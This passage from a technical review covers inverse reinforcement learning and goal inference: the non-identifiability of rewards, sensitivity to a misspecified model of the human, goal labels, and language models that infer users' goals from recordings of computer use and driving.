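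*Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* also cites OBSERVER, which learned operators by watching an expert. It suggests that such methods could supply or improve the models that recognisers need, but the recognisers in its tests used hand-written models. Ramírez and Geffner's approach came from planning research and needed no expert traces. On this evidence, plan recognition and learning from labelled experts developed mostly separately, and cloning was the main technique to pass from one to the other.

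## Inferring rewards, and why behaviour alone does not settle them

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert's behaviour and a model of what each action does, and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour does well. Unlike a goal recogniser, it doesn't need a list of candidate goals. A reward function can express how much the expert cares about each thing, so in principle it could capture more of the expert's motivation than a goal label. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and some of them imply opposite wishes.

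In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a reward function that would make them good at a task.

### Which rewards fit?

Ng and Russell assumed that the expert always acts optimally. A reward function then fits if, in every state, the expert's action leads to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. A state's value includes the later rewards the expert will collect by carrying on in the same way. With a reward for each state, the condition is:

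(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

R is the list of rewards. P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the expert's action and the alternative, respectively. I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture by Oh, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

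Suppose a driver can choose at each step whether to be at the station or on the street next, and always chooses the station. If γ is 0.5, the station is worth twice its own reward, because the driver stays there and the discounted later rewards add up to as much again. The street is worth its own reward plus the station's. The condition for the driver's choice to be optimal is therefore that the station's reward is at least as high as the street's.

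Rewards of 1 for the station and 0 for the street satisfy this, and so do 100 and 99, −1 and −5, and zero for both. If every state has a reward of zero, every action has the same reward, so all behaviour is optimal, including the behaviour in the recording. The zero reward therefore fits any expert and gives no information about them.

#### Choosing among the candidates

Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose. Maximum-margin methods pick the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the most, which excludes the zero reward because it gives no margin. The rewards also need a limit, since doubling them doubles the margin. If the driver's rewards must lie between −1 and 1, giving the station 1 and the street −1 produces the widest margin. Slides from Brown University (2024) add a penalty on the size of the rewards, so that fewer states have a nonzero reward.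 With a heavy enough penalty, the method would pick the zero reward in the driver's case.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be speed, distance from other cars and staying in lane. They gave driving as an example of a task where people find it hard to specify exactly how to trade such things off. Their assumption leaves only the weights to infer, but the method can't identify a motive that isn't among the features.

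Maximum-margin methods treat the expert's behaviour as clearly better than the alternatives, which fits poorly when people's behaviour varies. Maximum-entropy methods, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead assume Boltzmann rationality, meaning that the probability of a route is proportional to exp(its total reward). The expert is therefore more likely to take a better route, but not certain to.

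Suppose that on 100 mornings a driver takes the ring road 70 times, the high street 20 times and a back lane 10 times. These counts imply that the ring road's total reward is higher than the high street's by ln(70/20), or about 1.25, and higher than the back lane's by ln(70/10), or about 1.95. The zero reward no longer fits, because it predicts about 33 mornings for each route. But adding 5 to all three totals would not change the predictions, because only the differences affect the driver's choice.

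In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called a later version of this approach the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. The approach solves the zero-reward problem by assuming a particular relationship between what people want and what they do, and most of the remaining difficulties come from that assumption.

### Rewards written as programs

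A table of numbers is hard to read and may not be able to express a person's goals. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) represents rewards as short programs that read a record of what happened and return a score. A program can check whether something was true at any point or at the end, or whether several things happened in order. It could therefore reward the simulated ant for a jump that a test of the final state would miss.

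Researchers collected goals from people playing a game in which they choose the power and angle to launch a ball. The ball can hit bins, boxes, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. Each player explored a level for at least 30 seconds, invented a goal for it, described the goal in words and assigned points. One player wanted to "land the ball inside grey basket", with 10 points for the basket and 2 for breaking a box. The players then recorded at least six attempts at their own goals.

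The researchers had 394 goals after excluding people who ignored the instructions. A language model drafted a program for each description, and the researchers checked the drafts and corrected them where necessary.

To infer a goal from the recorded shots, their method does the following:

1. It simulates all 36,000 combinations of power and angle, and uses each candidate program to score the results.
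2. It spreads each score over nearby shots, so that a shot that just misses gets some credit.
3. It turns the scores into probabilities, with better shots more likely.
4. It multiplies the probabilities of the player's shots under each goal and picks the goal with the highest product.

Several shots can add up to strong evidence. If each of six shots is only twice as likely under one goal as under another, the six together are 64 times as likely.

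The method had to pick the right goal from a set of two to eight that people had invented for the same level. It did substantially better than chance for every number of goals, and better than chance on all ten versions of the levels. Davidson and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say it is far from perfect. They used 354 of the goals, leaving out those with too few attempts or too few successes. The method assumes that players were trying to score as highly as possible, though someone demonstrating a game may deliberately show a range of results.

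This test used people's own goals and imperfect attempts, whereas most tests use a program as the expert. The researchers knew the right answers because the players had written down their goals first. The task was still easier than open-ended inference, because every candidate was a goal that a person had invented for that level, and none was the zero reward or a reward for missing the basket.

Davidson and colleagues cite Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' recogniser as earlier work that handled simpler goals. They don't cite the Michigan systems, so asking players to label their own behaviour seems to have developed in parallel.

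### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a result about those excluded candidates in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

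Suppose a driver reaches a junction with a café to the left and a park to the right, and turns left. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for café | Reward for park | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward |
| Contrary | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward |
| Habitual | 0 | 0 | Always turns left |

To help, a self-driving car should go to the café if the driver is competent and to the park if the driver is contrary. If the driver is habitual, it doesn't matter where the car goes. The turn is not evidence for any of these explanations over the others, since all three predict it with certainty.

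The same is true of any behaviour and any reward function, because some planner will always produce exactly that behaviour when given that reward, even if it is only a planner that ignores the reward. Unless we assume something about the planner, behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an agent does under this much uncertainty, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

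They illustrate the problem with poker. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on her cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. She calls in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

#### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

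Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help rule out a contrary driver, even though such a driver sounds absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation.

Any explanation has to be able to produce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. If that program has a million lines, the habitual explanation adds one more, which sets every reward to zero, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Another very short explanation combines a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person did. Under this explanation, the person wanted every mistake they made, so a pilot wanted each stray movement of the stick.

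The right explanation has to contain more than one that only reproduces the behaviour, because it must also separate what the person wanted from what went wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would specify how strong this effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. Specific answers to all these questions add lines to the program.

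Examples support the conjecture that the right explanation is more complicated, but there is no proof. The result about the contrary explanation doesn't depend on this conjecture. The right explanation can be turned into the contrary one by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner reverse it back. This adds almost nothing to the length of the program, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposites.

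Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that count a program's running time, and found that these still allow the same kinds of degenerate explanation. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the habitual explanation and the one with a perfect planner. But Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other bad explanations, which split the complexity differently, would take their place. The requirement also wouldn't exclude the right explanation with its signs reversed, because reversing them barely changes how complicated the planner and the reward are.

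People nevertheless infer what others want all the time, and often agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can learn them from observation alone.

Researchers can sometimes inspect how an artificial expert works internally. In the poker example, one version of Alice could run a program that estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above 50%. Another could estimate her chances from Bob's behaviour and call if they are below 50%. Anyone reading the code could identify each version's goal, provided that the names in the code meant what they seemed to. Identifying a person's goal this way would require knowing what patterns in the brain represent.

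### Separating values from mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines that researchers have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. They only have to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was still far from solved, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

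More data can't help because the table already contains all the data. A more accurate model doesn't help either, since a perfect model of a chess player would predict the player's blunders as well as the good moves. An agent meant to play better than the player has to know which moves not to copy. Christiano writes that the model of human error "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

The clean-up effect in *Learning to Fly* is a small example. Pruning removed movements that varied from flight to flight, which amounts to assuming that mistakes are inconsistent. This made the autopilot smoother than the pilots, but if a pilot had come in too fast on every landing, the program would have kept the excess speed as part of the skill.

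Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. The ball game is such a domain. Its players mostly fail by aiming slightly wrong, so spreading credit to nearby shots is a suitable model of their errors. Christiano doubts that the approach could work for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about what a perfect decision-maker would do and a simple description of their mistakes may not exist.

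How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants to imitate an expert can use a reward that misrepresents the expert's intentions, as long as it produces good imitation. Such a reward would not help someone who wants to know the expert's motives.

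### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Nobody expects a model of human error to be perfect, so a nearly right model needs to give a nearly right reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this mathematically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and found that it is often not guaranteed.

One of their results concerns the discount γ, which sets how much a person cares about later rewards. Suppose a commuter can go straight to work, for a total reward of 0, or stop at a café on the way. Here are two possible reward functions for the stop:

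| | Reward on reaching the café | Reward on then reaching work | Total if γ = 0.95 | Total if γ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extreme | 96 | −100 | 1 | −1 |

The commuter's real reward is the mild one and the real γ is 0.97, so the commuter stops at the café. A learner that assumes a γ of 0.95 calculates that the stop is worth exactly 1 under both rewards, so it can't tell from the commuter's behaviour which is real and may choose the extreme one. But with a γ of 0.97, skipping the café is better under the extreme reward, even though the commuter wants to stop. If the rewards are more extreme, a smaller error in γ causes the same problem.

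A learner that is slightly wrong about the outcomes of actions has a similar problem. A gamble between +100 and −100 is worth 0 on average if the chance of winning is 50%, but 2 if it is 51%. Raising the stakes can make this difference arbitrarily large.

Skalse and Abate measure reward error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that, for all the standard models of behaviour, any error in γ or in the effects of actions, however small, can lead to a reward error of about 0.5, where the two rewards are practically unrelated.

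*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that a learner can be completely wrong about the rationality parameter β and still rank policies correctly. In the example of the three roads, doubling the assumed β would halve the inferred differences between the roads but leave the ring road ranked first.

These are worst cases, and one bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. Few real commuters would have rewards as extreme as 96 for visiting a café and −100 for arriving at work. Skalse and Abate suggest that researchers might avoid some of the problems by excluding strange rewards, but they would have to be sure that they had not excluded the true one.

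#### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both a bad case and a good one. In the bad case, they chose a person's biases to affect exactly the recorded actions, and a tiny bias caused a huge error in the inferred reward. They thought this was unlikely to happen by accident.

For the good case, they assume, roughly, that raising the reward for something never makes a person less likely to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. On average, the error in the reward then has a limit:

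squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The number c measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the error in the model halves the limit, so work on better models of people would be worthwhile. In simulated grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward, and the same was true with demonstrations from real people.

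Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a single reward to fit the data best, which is rarely true, and that nobody knows how often the assumption about preferences holds. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem where that assumption fails. The two results are compatible. Small errors may usually be harmless, but a researcher with one recording of one person has no general way to tell whether that case is an exception.

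*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference much more than people's irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a small reward nearby, unaware of a larger one further off. If a learner assumes the person can see both rewards, it infers that the small one must be nearly as good as the large one. A learner that accounts for the person's short-sightedness avoids this mistake.

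#### Results from 2025 and 2026

The model of a person can also be wrong because recordings leave out something the expert could see. A doctor may change a treatment because a patient looks pale, but if the medical record doesn't mention this, the decision looks like a mistake and the inferred reward is misleading. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) present a method that finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. Hanna and colleagues similarly infer a hidden vehicle from a stationary car.

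People also change as they practise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on people's mistakes assumed that behaviour stays the same over time. A new commuter may try the high street for a week to find out how slow it is, and an observer who assumes the commuter's habits are settled would mistake this for a preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) treats how far ahead a person looks as dependent on the situation.

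The expert's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's model of the world. So even someone who knew what a driver wanted might be unable to predict what the driver would do on unfamiliar roads.

There may be no sign that a model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, but this reward need not be the agent's own. Even with plenty of data, a learner can therefore reach a precise and stable answer that does not describe what the agent wants.

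### Ways to narrow the possibilities

All the replies to these problems add an assumption or a new kind of data.

Most methods in this field assume that people are roughly competent, which rules out the contrary driver. The assumption is reasonable for experts, whom researchers choose for their competence. It is less reliable when experts make the same mistake consistently, because a learner that allows only for random slips will treat a consistent mistake as a preference.

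One approach is to learn people's biases on tasks with known goals. If researchers ask a driver to go to the station, and the driver turns left when the quickest route is to the right, they learn something about how the driver plans. They can then use this to infer the driver's goal on journeys where they don't know it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that it might be possible to learn consistent biases while keeping the learned planner close to optimal. But the tests were simple simulations, and the planning software wasn't yet good enough for the method to be practical. The method also relies on people having the same biases in every task, which the paper calls a very strong assumption, since a driver who is careless on familiar roads may be careful on the way to an airport.

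Observing a person in several environments can narrow down what their reward is. If the café moves to the right-hand side and the driver now turns right, the driver wasn't turning left simply out of habit. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that combining environments reduces the ambiguity of the reward for one standard model of behaviour. The review of dynamic discrete choice describes another result, that a reward can transfer to new environments if the training ones differ enough, even when it isn't fully determined. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that performs a series of tasks for a person and gets a demonstration whenever its choice surprises them. The aim is to limit the number of surprises.

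However, no number of environments can solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. A contrary driver who dislikes the café would also follow it to the right-hand side, and so would a driver with a more complicated habit, such as heading for the nearest coffee sign without wanting anything there.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with the set of feasible rewards instead of choosing one. This represents the uncertainty more accurately, and an agent could avoid actions that are very bad under even one reward in the set. But the set is useful only if an assumption about the expert has already made it small.

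#### Demonstrators who act to teach

A person who knows that someone is learning from them can choose actions that make the goal obvious. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, give the example of three blocks on a table, with the red and green blocks close together and the blue one further away. The teacher wants to show that blue should be next to green. Moving the blue block to the green one would also leave it near the red one, so the learner couldn't tell which of the two blocks mattered. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear.

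They tested this with two simulated robots, so the expert was again a program. The teacher first learned to reach all 35 possible goals. One version of the teacher got an extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its movements, which made it favour movements that were easy to interpret. When two goals could be achieved at the same time, this version gave ambiguous demonstrations in 9% of cases, compared with 64% for the teacher without the extra reward.

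Some learners had the same extra training, using their own movements. Every learner inferred goals with Bayes' rule, by asking how likely it would have been to move that way itself if it had each goal. The table shows how often it was right:

| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 31% | 75% |
| Trained to be clear | Ordinary | 50% | 80% |
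| Ordinary | Trained to infer | 61% | 76% |
| Trained to be clear | Trained to infer | 69% | 85% |

Training the teacher and training the learner both helped most when demonstrations were scarce, which is when a human teacher would need such training. With 100 demonstrations, training only the learner helped more than training only the teacher.

The two robots had the same body, possible actions and list of goals, and the teacher told the learner whether each guess was right. A person teaching a robot shares much less with it, and neither robot had a model of the other that would let it adapt. The approach also requires demonstrators who are trying to teach. Behaviour capture usually starts from recordings of pilots or players at work, who may not be trying to be clear.

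### Does a goal label settle it?

Asking the driver seems the obvious way to choose between the explanations. If the driver turns left and labels the turn "going to the café", the explanation that assumes a competent driver seems right.

A label doesn't strictly settle what a driver wants, because writing a label is also behaviour. A contrary driver who wants the park but gets everything wrong would turn left and then write "café". A habitual driver might write "café" after every left turn without wanting anything. Christiano's table of everything a person would do includes their answers to every possible question, and he still considers the problem unsolved. To learn from a label, an observer has to assume that people usually name what they want.

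That is still easier to accept than the assumption it replaces. To name a destination, a driver only needs to know where they meant to go, but to act well they must also know the roads, plan a route and carry it out. A label can also correct a wrong inference from an action. Suppose a driver is equally likely to want the café or the station, and takes the right turning for either 80% of the time. After a turn towards the café, an observer should think there is an 80% chance that the driver wants the café. If the driver then writes "station", and such labels are right 95% of the time, the probability of the station rises to 83%. The observer can conclude that the turn was probably a mistake, which they could not have inferred from the trace alone.

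The calculation works only if errors in the label are independent of errors in the action. A driver who labels the recording afterwards may write "café" because they ended up there and enjoyed it. The label then repeats the outcome and adds no information about the driver's original goal. This is another reason to collect goals before or during the performance. Davidson and colleagues, for example, had players write their goals before recording their attempts.

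Psychologists' doubts about self-reports apply here too, and more strongly to biases than to goals. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change people's judgements of their own values, so they reject asking people to assess their own rationality as a simple solution. A driver is probably reliable when saying "I was going to the station", but less so when saying "I only took the high street by mistake".

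A label also leaves much of the reward undetermined. "Going to the station" could describe a driver who would run a red light to catch a train or one who would rather miss the train. Behaviour can help distinguish them, because drivers reveal how they trade time against risk each time they approach an amber light. A learner that infers the destination from the label and the trade-offs from recorded behaviour needs less information from each source than a learner that has only one of them.

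Researchers can partly check whether experts label their goals accurately by giving them a goal and seeing whether their labels match it. Sammut and colleagues' pilots followed a set flight plan, so a wrong label would have been easy to spot. But people can name a goal they have just been given more easily than one they formed themselves in the middle of a game, so this check would probably make labels look more accurate than they are.

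## Language models that write the goal labels

A language model can now do much of the labelling that Könik and Laird asked of their experts. It reads a recording of someone at work and describes in ordinary sentences what the person was trying to do. Engineers then train an agent on the labelled recording, or give the label to an agent as guidance. Because the model writes free text, nobody has to draw up the kind of list of possible goals that Darmok 2 required for its goal matrix.

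*Thought Cloning* (2023) was an early test of whether such sentences help a learner. Each moment in its training data has an observation, a thought in words and an action. One part of the learner uses the task, the observations so far and its earlier thoughts to write the next thought. The other part uses the task, the observations and the new thought to choose an action. The study compared this learner with an ordinary behavioural clone and with a copy of the two-part learner that was not trained on the thoughts. The full version did better than both, so training on the thoughts helped beyond any gain from a bigger network. But the thoughts and actions came from a program, which can report its current subgoal exactly, so the study left open how to get accurate thoughts from people.

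### From a recording to a label

One answer is to have a language model write them. *OpenCUA* is an open-source collection of tools, data and models for agents that operate computers, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, describe in enough detail to follow a recording through. One of its example tasks is to insert a table with five rows and two columns into a slide called "Features". A task like this goes through roughly six stages:

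1. A recording tool stores the screen as video, along with every mouse and keyboard signal and a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen. A typical task produces thousands of these low-level events.
2. Fixed rules compress the events into a few actions. A mouse movement that ends in a click becomes one click, and separate key presses become one piece of typed text. The software pairs each action with the screen just before it. For a click, it goes back to before the mouse started moving, because a pointer already resting on "Table" would give the answer away.
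3. A language model describes each step, comparing the screens before and after.
4. The recording gets a label for its overall intention. In OpenCUA, the person recorded writes it and a model makes it more precise. In other projects, a model infers it from the steps.
5. People or software filter out mistaken steps and unclear recordings.
6. Engineers train an agent to produce the right action from the intention and the screen.

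Suppose the person opens the wrong window first. The second and third stages might then produce this:

| Compressed action | Model's description |
|---|---|
| Click on slide 3 | Opens the "Features" slide |
| Click on "Insert", then "Chart" | Opens the chart window |
| Press Escape | Closes the chart window without adding a chart |
| Click on "Insert", then "Table" | Opens the table window |
| Type 5, press Tab, type 2, press Enter | Inserts a table with five rows and two columns |

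A model could infer the intention "insert a 5-by-2 table on the Features slide" from these descriptions, and a filter could mark the chart window as a mistake. The label is correct, but it leaves out why the table has five rows. If the person had five features to list, an agent making the same slide for a product with seven features should insert seven rows.

Researchers at Google tested whether a model could infer the intention like this, with no help from the person.

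### Recovering the instruction

*Identifying User Goals from UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2024) uses recordings that other researchers had made to train agents. Each recording shows someone carrying out a written instruction on a website or an Android phone. Berkovitch and colleagues hid the instruction and asked models to work it out from the screenshots and actions. They present this task as an extension of plan recognition in which the model writes the goal as a sentence instead of choosing it from a list.

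Two descriptions match if carrying out either one would also carry out the other. "Buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" and "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh" match only partly, because doing the first always achieves the second, but doing the second may not achieve the first. To measure how well people do at this task, two language researchers each described 50 recordings from each source. The models' figures are based on 100 recordings from each source.

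| Descriptions compared | Full matches, web | Full matches, Android |
|---|---|---|
| One person's and the other person's | 81% | 94% |
| A person's and the original instruction | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro's and the original instruction | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4's and the original instruction | 44% | 59% |

Those models are now old, but the human scores are still informative because they depend partly on what a recording contains. On Android, the two people agreed with each other much more often than with the instruction. Berkovitch and colleagues give the example of an instruction to turn on the WiFi when it was already on. The recording shows someone opening the WiFi settings and stopping, so an observer writes "show WiFi settings". Most descriptions that didn't match the instruction were too general rather than completely wrong. Observers can agree with each other and still miss the goal,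 which is a reason to be careful with agreement scores like those for BDD-X's driving explanations.

#### Summarising the steps first

Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (*Small Models, Big Results*, 2025) wanted a model small enough to run on a phone, so that private screenshots could stay on the device. Small models did poorly when interpreting a whole recording at once, so the researchers split the task into two parts.

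In the first stage, the model summarises each action, using the actions just before and after it as context. It describes the screen and the action in separate fields, and puts any guesses about the person's intention in a third field, which the software deletes. Cohen and colleagues had found that such guesses could mislead the second stage, where another model reads all the summaries and writes the overall intention.

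The summaries sometimes lacked details that were in the original instruction, so training the second model to reproduce the instruction also taught it to make details up. The researchers fixed this by having a language model remove details from the training instructions that the summaries lacked.

They scored the results with a measure called BiFact, which splits each description into separate facts. Say the instruction is to book a flight to Los Angeles on Friday, and the model writes "book a cheap flight to Los Angeles". Two of the model's three facts are right, so its precision is 2/3. It has also found two of the three true facts, so its recall is 2/3. The F1 score combines the two:

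| Model and method | F1, web | F1, Android |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, whole recording at once | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Small model, summaries first | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Large model, whole recording at once | 0.73 | 0.63 |

The small model therefore matched or slightly beat a much larger one. Only part of its improvement came from summarising, because the researchers had also trained its second stage for the task. Without that training, the two-stage method scored 0.72 on the web recordings, so summarising accounts for about 70% of the gain there.

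The researchers also asked experts to write their own descriptions of 100 Android recordings. The small model scored 0.70 against these and 0.60 against the original instructions, so it was better at writing what another observer would write than at recovering what the person had set out to do. This is partly because some instructions left no evidence in the recording. For example, if someone is told to delete every email from a particular sender and there aren't any, the recording contains no deletion.

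Everyday computer use would be harder to interpret. Cohen and colleagues note that real users move between applications and change their goals while working. *FC-MIR* (2025) adds that real recordings contain many redundant actions, while earlier tests mostly used recordings of a single completed task. The correct answer in these tests was also an instruction that existed before the recording began, so a model that recovers it has identified the task, but not necessarily why anyone would want to do it.

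### A reason for every click

OpenCUA's data contains 22,625 tasks averaging 18.6 steps each. Wang and colleagues first trained models on the goals, screens and actions alone, which is goal-conditioned behavioural cloning. These models completed only 4.4% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use.

They then had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write an "inner monologue" for each step. The model first checks whether the step was correct. If it was, the model writes the reasoning behind the action, including what has happened so far and what to do next. If the step was a mistake, the software leaves it out of the training examples but keeps the explanation of what went wrong. In the slide task, the agent would learn to close a chart window it had opened by accident, but not to open one. Ordinary clones often lack such examples of recovering from errors.

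The model can identify the mistake because it has the person's written goal. Opening the chart window would have been sensible if the person had wanted a chart. This is a practical way to separate goals from errors, though it depends on the language model's judgement of what a sensible person would do.

Wang and colleagues tested several parts of the method on OSWorld:

| Comparison | Tasks completed |
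|---|---|
| Training with short reasoning | 11.5% |
| Training with long reasoning that reflects on errors | 15.3% |
| Training only on reasoning followed by an action | 13.1% |
| Training on a mixture that also includes plain actions and screen descriptions | 18.5% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of the longer reasoning, since both models learned from the same 17,000 recordings. They don't show how much reasoning adds compared with none. The rise from 4.4% to 18.5% comes closer to showing that, but the researchers also changed other parts of the training, such as the mixture of data.

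Another test suggests that the written reasons were useful mainly as training material, and that the agent doesn't need to write them while it works. The model that completed 18.5% of tasks when it reasoned before each action still completed 16.9% when it only stated the action.

A larger OpenCUA model completed 45% of tasks in a corrected version of the test, compared with 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model of the time. Its general approach resembles Könik and Laird's, in which a person performs a task and names the goal, and software works out the rest. But *OpenCUA* doesn't cite the Michigan work, and seems to have been developed independently.

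### Causes of driving decisions

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, applies machine-written labels to driving. Each label pairs a driving decision with its causes, such as slowing to give way because a pedestrian is stepping onto a crossing. Annotators choose the decision from a fixed list but can describe the causes freely. The list separates giving way from pulling over, so a driver who stops for a pedestrian should get a different label from one who stops for a passenger.

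The labelling procedure deals with an error that is easy to make when explaining a recording afterwards. An annotator who has watched the whole video may write that the driver braked because a child ran out, even if the child appeared only after the driver had braked. NVIDIA's annotators therefore work in two stages:

1. They watch the two seconds before the decision and list anything that could have caused it.
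2. They watch the next six seconds, choose the decision that the driver made, and explain it using only the causes on their list, plus the route or traffic rules where relevant.

If nothing on the list explains the decision, they mark the cause as unobserved. They also have to prefer the immediate cause. When a car is waiting in a queue at a red light, the immediate cause is the stopped car in front, not the light.

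People check only about 10% of the data, and software labels the rest. It finds decision points by looking for changes in the car's motion, much as Darmok 2 looked for moments when a goal became true.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains how the trained system uses the labels. One part of the system learns to write the causes from camera images and the car's recent movement. A second part plans the car's path and can access the first part's internal representation of the scene and the written causes, so the explanation can influence the driving.

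The complete system planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that learned only from paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning and make the actions consistent with it, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the labels.

*Alpamayo-R1* cites BDD-X as an early collection of human-written explanations. *WorkDrive* (2026) cites *Alpamayo-R1* and applies the same kind of label to roadworks.

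These labels include triggers, which Könik and Laird's goal labels left out, but they give little information about higher goals. "Pull over" could describe a driver who is collecting a passenger or one who feels ill. The two-second limit also excludes some real causes, since a driver may be responding to a person they noticed at the kerb five seconds earlier.

### A running account of a person's aims

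Other systems collect evidence about a person over days instead of labelling one task. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes one that takes in screenshots, emails and notifications and writes short statements about the user. After seeing a wedding invitation, for example, it might write that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. Each statement has a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go out of date. When new evidence arrives, the system looks up related statements and revises them.

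Unlike in most of the tests above, the people whose data the system used judged its statements themselves. Eighteen people each gave the system 200 emails and judged ten of its statements. They rated 76% as accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. A simpler version that couldn't look up or revise old statements scored nearly as well (74%), so accuracy alone is not very hard to achieve. Many true statements are obvious, and many aren't about goals.

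The full system's main advantage was more useful confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that could revise statements but not look up related ones. In a second test, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They rated 79% of the statements as accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 50%. The errors came mostly from confidence scores that were too low, which is safer than scores that are too high.

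The system's privacy filter uses information it already has about the person to guess what they would want to keep out. Participants still flagged seven of the 180 statements from the email test as privacy violations. One was surprised to see friends' names. Another got statements based on a phishing email, which the system had treated as evidence of the person's interests. A recording includes things that other people do to the user, and a model can mistake these for the user's goals.

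In the screen test, one participant objected to the system saving inferences about sensitive topics, and two sometimes forgot it was running. All five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or of their acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed the system without knowing and trusting the researcher.

#### Letting people correct the account

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) inferred higher-level goals. Their system, Tempo, groups on-screen events into actions, actions into activities, and activities into "strivings", or long-term aims. For example, if someone compares house prices in a spreadsheet and messages a partner about schools, Tempo could group these as planning a move and infer that the person is trying to find a more affordable city.

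The same behaviour would fit someone who wants a stable home for a growing family, or someone leaving a community where they no longer belong. Sapkota and colleagues argue that more data or a better model can't always settle which goal a person has. Tempo therefore asks people twelve questions about their lives before it starts. It also lets them edit its conclusions and treats those edits as constraints on later inferences.

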